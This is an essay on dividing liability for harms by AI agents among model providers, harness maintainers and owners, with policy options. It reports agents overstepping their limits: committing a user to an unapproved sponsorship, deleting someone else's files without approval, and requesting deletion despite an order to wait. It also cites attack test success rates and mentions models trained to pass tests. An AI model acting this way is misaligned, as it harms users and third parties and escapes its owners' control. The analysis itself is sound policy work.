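*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case that the New York Times reported in March. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a 24,000 Swiss franc (about $31,000) corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had set the goal, but the sponsorship first appeared in the agent's output.

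One objection is that a model is a general-purpose tool. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), argued that a model's creator can't guarantee that nobody will use it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser or word processor can. This comparison works when a person has a model write a threatening letter, because the person chose the threat. It fits Heyneman's case poorly, because his agent committed him to a sponsorship, which a word processor can't do.

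*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a different objection, based on a "downstream principle" that whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting it. On this view, the provider only made a suggestion, and the agent software is responsible for following the model's recommendation and activating the tools. But the model also receives input from the agent software, and the paper makes the model's side responsible for assessing that input, so the principle makes both parties, including the provider, partly responsible.

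Tests support the view that both the model and the harness contribute to security failures. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 205 attack tests on combinations of models and harnesses. With the Kimi K2.5 model, attempts to spread to other machines succeeded 8.33% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67% in KimiClaw, a hosted service based on OpenClaw. With OpenClaw as the harness, attempts to steal data succeeded 20% of the time with Kimi K2.5 and never with GPT-5.4-Mini. The tests fell into 13 categories averaging about 16 tests each, so the difference in data theft may reflect only a few tests. The tests covered attacks rather than accidents, but a provider that blamed only the harness or a maintainer who blamed only the model would be ignoring part of the evidence.

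Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* argues that the more autonomous an agent is, the less we can ascribe its actions to someone else. That may be true of blame, but people also have duties regarding things they don't fully control. A professor whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed compared AI to a dog, noting that someone who is bitten sues the owner. The comparison is harder to apply to an amateur-built agent, because the amateur runs the agent but the provider developed and trained the model.

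### Foreseeable harm and missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the best-known argument against expecting too much of a model in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is a phishing email, which may contain only a request to open a link before a deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails in general. They conclude that most defences against misuse must be outside the model, such as email scanners.

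An amateur's agent often lacks context in the same way. A request to delete a folder may look the same to the provider whether the folder holds old downloads or the only copy of the caterer's invoices. Training can't supply that information if it isn't in the prompt.

The essay doesn't free providers from responsibility, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. It says that it is mainly about misuse and that its argument applies "less strongly" to failures such as accidents and prompt injection. It also says that anyone who hosts a model should meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, and that developers morally ought to bear some of the social costs because they collect the profits. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that ruling out either is unhelpful.

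In some agent accidents, the model has all the context it needs, as when the prompt says "don't action until I tell you to" and the model requests a deletion anyway. In others, the model lacks context, as when the prompt doesn't mention that a folder belongs to someone else, but it could still ask before doing something irreversible. A provider can train and test models to follow instructions to wait and to ask before irreversible actions, without knowing anything about a particular owner.

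Whether a harm is foreseeable also depends on how generally it is described. A provider could not have predicted a sponsorship at Davos, but anyone who trains agents can predict that some will make commitments their users never approved. Yao accepts that this general foresight can establish a duty of care, but adds that it doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties.

*The factory gate fallacy*, a forum post, argues that if safety depends on how a system relates to its surroundings, some of the people who understand safety have to work where the system runs, rather than at the laboratories. A hospital can hire such people, but a hobbyist with an OpenClaw agent usually has nobody. The need for local expertise is therefore also a reason to build in protection before the model reaches the hobbyist.

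### The cost of prevention

American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent:

*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L*

Here *B* is the total cost of the precaution to the provider and owners, *L* is the loss from an accident, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of an accident without the precaution and with it. Suppose 100,000 owners each have a 1% chance a year of an accident that costs $500. A new warning that halved that chance would prevent $250,000 of losses a year, or $2.50 per owner. If the warning costs the provider $50,000 to build and run, it passes easily. An equally effective approval step that takes each owner an hour a year fails, because almost everyone values an hour at more than $2.50.

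The result depends on the size of the loss. If 1% of the accidents also did $100,000 of damage to a stranger, the average loss would rise from $500 to $1,500, and the same precaution would be worth $7.50 per owner. Nobody has reliable figures for either kind of accident, so an argument that a precaution is obviously cheap enough usually relies on a guess about rare, expensive accidents.

Holding providers responsible could reduce people's privacy, a harm that wouldn't appear in the companies' accounts. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that duties on the companies that train models could encourage widespread surveillance, for example if compliance required them to store chat logs for long periods. An agent's logs may also include messages from people who never agreed to any provider's terms.

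*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower method for tracing an agent that is harming someone. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team. That body puts distinctive text, such as an invented reference code, into a message that the agent will read. When the agent's harness sends the message to the provider's model, the code enters the provider's logs. The body then gives the code and a short time window to the provider, which searches its logs for a match to find the account. The provider can then warn the owner, or slow or suspend the agent. Some owners may try to evade tracing by rewriting incoming text. To trace their agents, the method uses combinations of topic, tone and layout, which are harder to remove without making the agent worse at its job.

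The simple codes worked almost perfectly in tests where the owner wasn't trying to hide. The search covers a few minutes of traffic, so nobody has to read everyone's conversations. The provider still has to keep logs it can link to accounts, and somebody has to decide who may request a search, since the same method could unmask an owner who has done nothing wrong. The method suits an agent that keeps sending harassing messages, but it couldn't have helped the caterer, because an agent that has finished deleting files may never read another message from the victim.

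The privacy objection is strong against monitoring for careless behaviour, because a person or program has to read customers' prompts. It is weak against precautions that don't require this. A provider can train a model to ask before irreversible steps without reading any customer's messages, and can set a default spending cap using only billing records.

### The owner's choice and the victim's loss

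Adults may take risks with their own property. Even after the cancellation, Bird thought his agent's usefulness justified its permissions, and a provider that overruled such owners would be treating them like children. In Yao's account, an owner who knowingly puts an agent in an autonomous mode after a meaningful warning can bear more of the fault, provided that the permission was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk.

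An owner can accept a risk to their own inbox, but not a risk to someone else, such as the person first on a waiting list. Yao similarly argues that permission to "send replies autonomously" doesn't entitle an agent to publish false accusations about someone. Informed choice is also rarer than the objection implies, because many owners never changed the default settings and may not know what those settings allow.

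Free choice is a weaker answer to the point about compensation, because an injured stranger may be unable to find the owner, and a hobbyist may have no savings. But this is a reason to make sure that somebody can pay, not necessarily the provider. Many countries require drivers to have insurance against injuring other people, and don't make the manufacturer pay whenever a driver can't. Compulsory insurance for agent owners would protect victims in a similar way. It would also require a way to identify owners, and for someone whose agent books gym classes, the burden of paperwork might outweigh the expected harm.

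### Profit and the cost to small developers

Profit alone is a weak reason to hold a provider responsible for harm caused by agents that run on its model. An electricity company earns money from every power tool its customers run, and nobody expects it to pay for the injuries those tools cause. The argument is stronger when combined with control, because a provider can change how its model behaves, whereas an electricity company can't make a saw safer.

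Howard's other worry was that if creators of general-purpose tools were liable for harmful uses, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build them. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses, such as healthcare, instead. That approach could be worse for amateurs than the one he opposed, because it would put the duties on the people who apply the model, and amateurs have even less money for lawyers than a small model company.

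A provider can also spread a cost across all its customers. In the earlier example, ordinary accidents cause $500,000 of losses a year, or $5 for each of the 100,000 owners. A provider could recover that by charging slightly more for tokens, though careful owners would then subsidise careless ones. A single claim of $10 million would add $100 per owner, so a provider's willingness to serve hobbyists would depend on how likely it thought a disaster was.

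### Changing one fact at a time

The caterer's case, in which the model followed a careless skill and the harness deleted the files without asking, can test the argument.

If the owner had written "never delete anything that belongs to someone else", and the prompt showed who owned the files, the provider's part in the harm would be much larger, because the model would have had both the rule and the relevant fact. But someone would have to check that the rule reached the model. If the harness had dropped it while compressing the conversation, the fault would move to the maintainers. Yao would let a court draw conclusions against whichever party controlled a missing log. In an amateur build, the provider may have the text of the prompt while the owner has the record of what the harness did, so each could lack evidence needed to determine fault.

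Suppose instead that the harness had required approval for every deletion, and the owner had switched this off after reading a warning. The owner deserves more blame for deliberately removing a precaution that would have worked. The owner should probably also pay a larger share of the compensation, and the provider a smaller one. But the provider's duty to train the model well hardly changes, because providers sell API access knowing that many agents run unattended, just as car manufacturers fit seat belts knowing that some drivers speed.

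If the harness lacked an approval step by default, the owner made no such choice, and the main duty falls on the maintainers. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent must describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. He counts irreversible actions and those that affect third parties as high-risk, and deleting a stranger's files is both. Yao mostly assigns this duty to "the developer", but that is one party for Claude Code and at least two for OpenClaw. The maintainers, unlike the provider, can add the confirmation step, but they may not have the provider's money. Separating duty from payment is useful here because a volunteer can owe people a safer default without being able to pay for every accident the harness causes.

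Warning signs about a model call for different responses than warning signs about one customer's agent. If the provider's tests had shown that the model tended to delete files without asking, the provider would have had a reason to retrain it or warn all its customers. If the provider had seen this owner's agent delete other people's files twice before, it would have had a reason to contact the owner or suspend the account. Blaming the provider would be justified if it had failed to act in either situation, but it was not justified in the original case.

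But a rule that punishes only companies that saw warning signs would give companies a reason not to look for them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this incentive in testing for misuse. A developer that finds a danger it can't fix has to admit that it knew about the danger when it released the model, so it is better off not finding out. To avoid this, a rule would have to judge providers by what they would have learned from reasonable testing and attention to complaints.

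In the last variation, the owner runs an open-weight model at home, so nobody can trace the agent through a provider's logs, warn the owner or close an account. The company that released the model could still have trained it to ask before deleting files, and its choices contributed to the loss. If the owner rents access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, the duties are divided between the developer, which can influence the model's behaviour, and the host, which can set spending caps and keep logs. Williams and colleagues note that many duties on upstream developers would be impractical for open models, partly because anyone with the weights can undo the training.

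### Four possible rules

A government could leave the matter to providers' contracts, set duties about how models behave, add duties about how providers run their platforms, or make providers pay for all the harm their models help cause. Nobody has measured how these options affect amateur agents, so the entries below are predictions.

| Rule | Safety | Privacy | Access for amateurs |
|---|---|---|---|
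| Contract terms only | Depends on owners, many of whom don't know how to be careful | No new monitoring | Open to anyone who accepts the terms |
| Duties about model behaviour | Fewer harmful steps in every harness that uses the model | Little effect | Little effect, though some models may refuse or ask more |
| Added platform duties | Smaller bills and quicker action against persistent harm; little protection against one sudden deletion | Minor for spending caps, serious for monitoring of prompts | Slightly more setup |
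| Full liability | Strong pressure on providers, possibly less care by owners | Probably identity checks and close monitoring | Higher prices, or only approved harnesses |

Even when only contract terms apply, providers have reasons to make their models safe, since they can lose customers after accidents. But their policies make the owners of agents responsible for what the agents do, and formal pressure on one party can change another's behaviour. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a game-theory model. In it, a provider develops a product to some level of safety, a second company builds on it and may make it safer, and the two share the revenue.

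The effect appears even in a small example. Let *x* be the level of safety the provider reaches and *y* the final level. If revenue rises with safety and the companies split it equally, their profits might be:

*U*ₚ = 2*y* − *x*²

*U*ᵦ = 2*y* − (*y* − *x*)²

Here *U*ₚ is the provider's profit and *U*ᵦ is the builder's. The squared terms are the cost of each company's safety work, which rises faster the more of that work the company does. The provider moves first and can predict the builder's response.

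| Minimum required by law | *x* | *y* | Provider's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Builder must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Provider must reach 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.99 | 3.2 |
| Provider 1.1 and builder 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

In a simple numerical example, the provider and the builder each add one unit of safety when there is no rule. If the law requires only the builder to bring the product up to 1.8 units, the provider can stop contributing, because the builder must do all the work to stay in the market. The product is then less safe than it was without the rule, with 1.8 units instead of two. If the law requires both to contribute, safety rises and both earn more than they did without a rule, because each can rely on the other's effort.

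In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a rule on builders alone to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient and lets their suppliers relax. He also says that the research doesn't measure any existing law. The game it models fits hobbyists only loosely, because they share no revenue with Anthropic and may ignore a safety standard they can't meet. If anything, that makes a rule aimed only at builders less promising than the game suggests.

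Duties about model behaviour would require providers to test whether their models do things like delete data without permission or ignore an order to stop, and to fix or disclose what they find. This rule fits the cases best because the model's trainer could have done something useful in every one, even when nobody served the model over an API. It would also help owners who never read warnings. But regulators would have to choose the tests, and providers might train their models to pass them without improving how the models behave in an unfamiliar harness. A model that asks for permission too often would also annoy careful owners, some of whom would switch to a less cautious model.

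Calls for platform duties predate OpenClaw. In early 2024, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, complained in *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* that providers put more safeguards on their own products than on API access. It urged them to enforce their policies, build better tools for managing API access and let people report problems. It also rejected any system that held only one party accountable. For today's agents, platform duties might include a low default spending cap that the owner can raise, a warning about a harness with a known flaw, and a way for strangers to report an agent.

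Williams and colleagues favour something between these last two rules. They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone, binding duties for upstream developers to consider how others may modify their models, and close monitoring of downstream developers before regulating them. Under the guidance, providers would notify downstream developers, where possible, when a modification seems to have increased the risk. They count the software around a model as a modification, so the author of a harness is a downstream developer, but they exclude people who use a model as it is. It is unclear whether an OpenClaw owner who installs someone else's harness would count as a downstream developer. The article concentrates on severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the direct duties it considers would mostly apply to people who knowingly weaken a model's safeguards. Most careless hobbyists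 would have no new duties. This keeps access open, but only voluntary guidance would address their carelessness, and they may never read it.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, responds to the Hugging Face breach by arguing for full liability. American courts already apply this rule to activities such as blasting with explosives. Whoever carries out the activity pays for the damage, however careful they were, because care can't remove the danger. Porcaro argues that advanced AI also creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. The comparison suits a laboratory testing a model's ability to break into computers, but it is less convincing for an agent that sorts email, where an approval step or a backup would prevent most of the damage.

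Full liability would give victims a defendant who can pay and spare them the difficulty of proving what went wrong in training. It would also give providers good reason to refuse customers they can't supervise. But owners might be less careful if they knew the provider would pay, unless it could recover part of the money from owners who had removed the safeguards. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) supports holding AI companies liable but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. Compensation doesn't establish which tests a provider should run, and it can't restore a victim's photographs if they had no backup.

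A government could apply the stricter rule only to strangers' losses and leave owners to bear their own. The gym member could then claim compensation from Anthropic without proving a flaw in Claude's training, while Heyneman would still have to pay for his own trip to Davos. Providers would face less liability for hobbyists' lost files, but they would still have a reason to watch or refuse any agent that can write to other people or change their records, which is the kind many amateurs most want to build.
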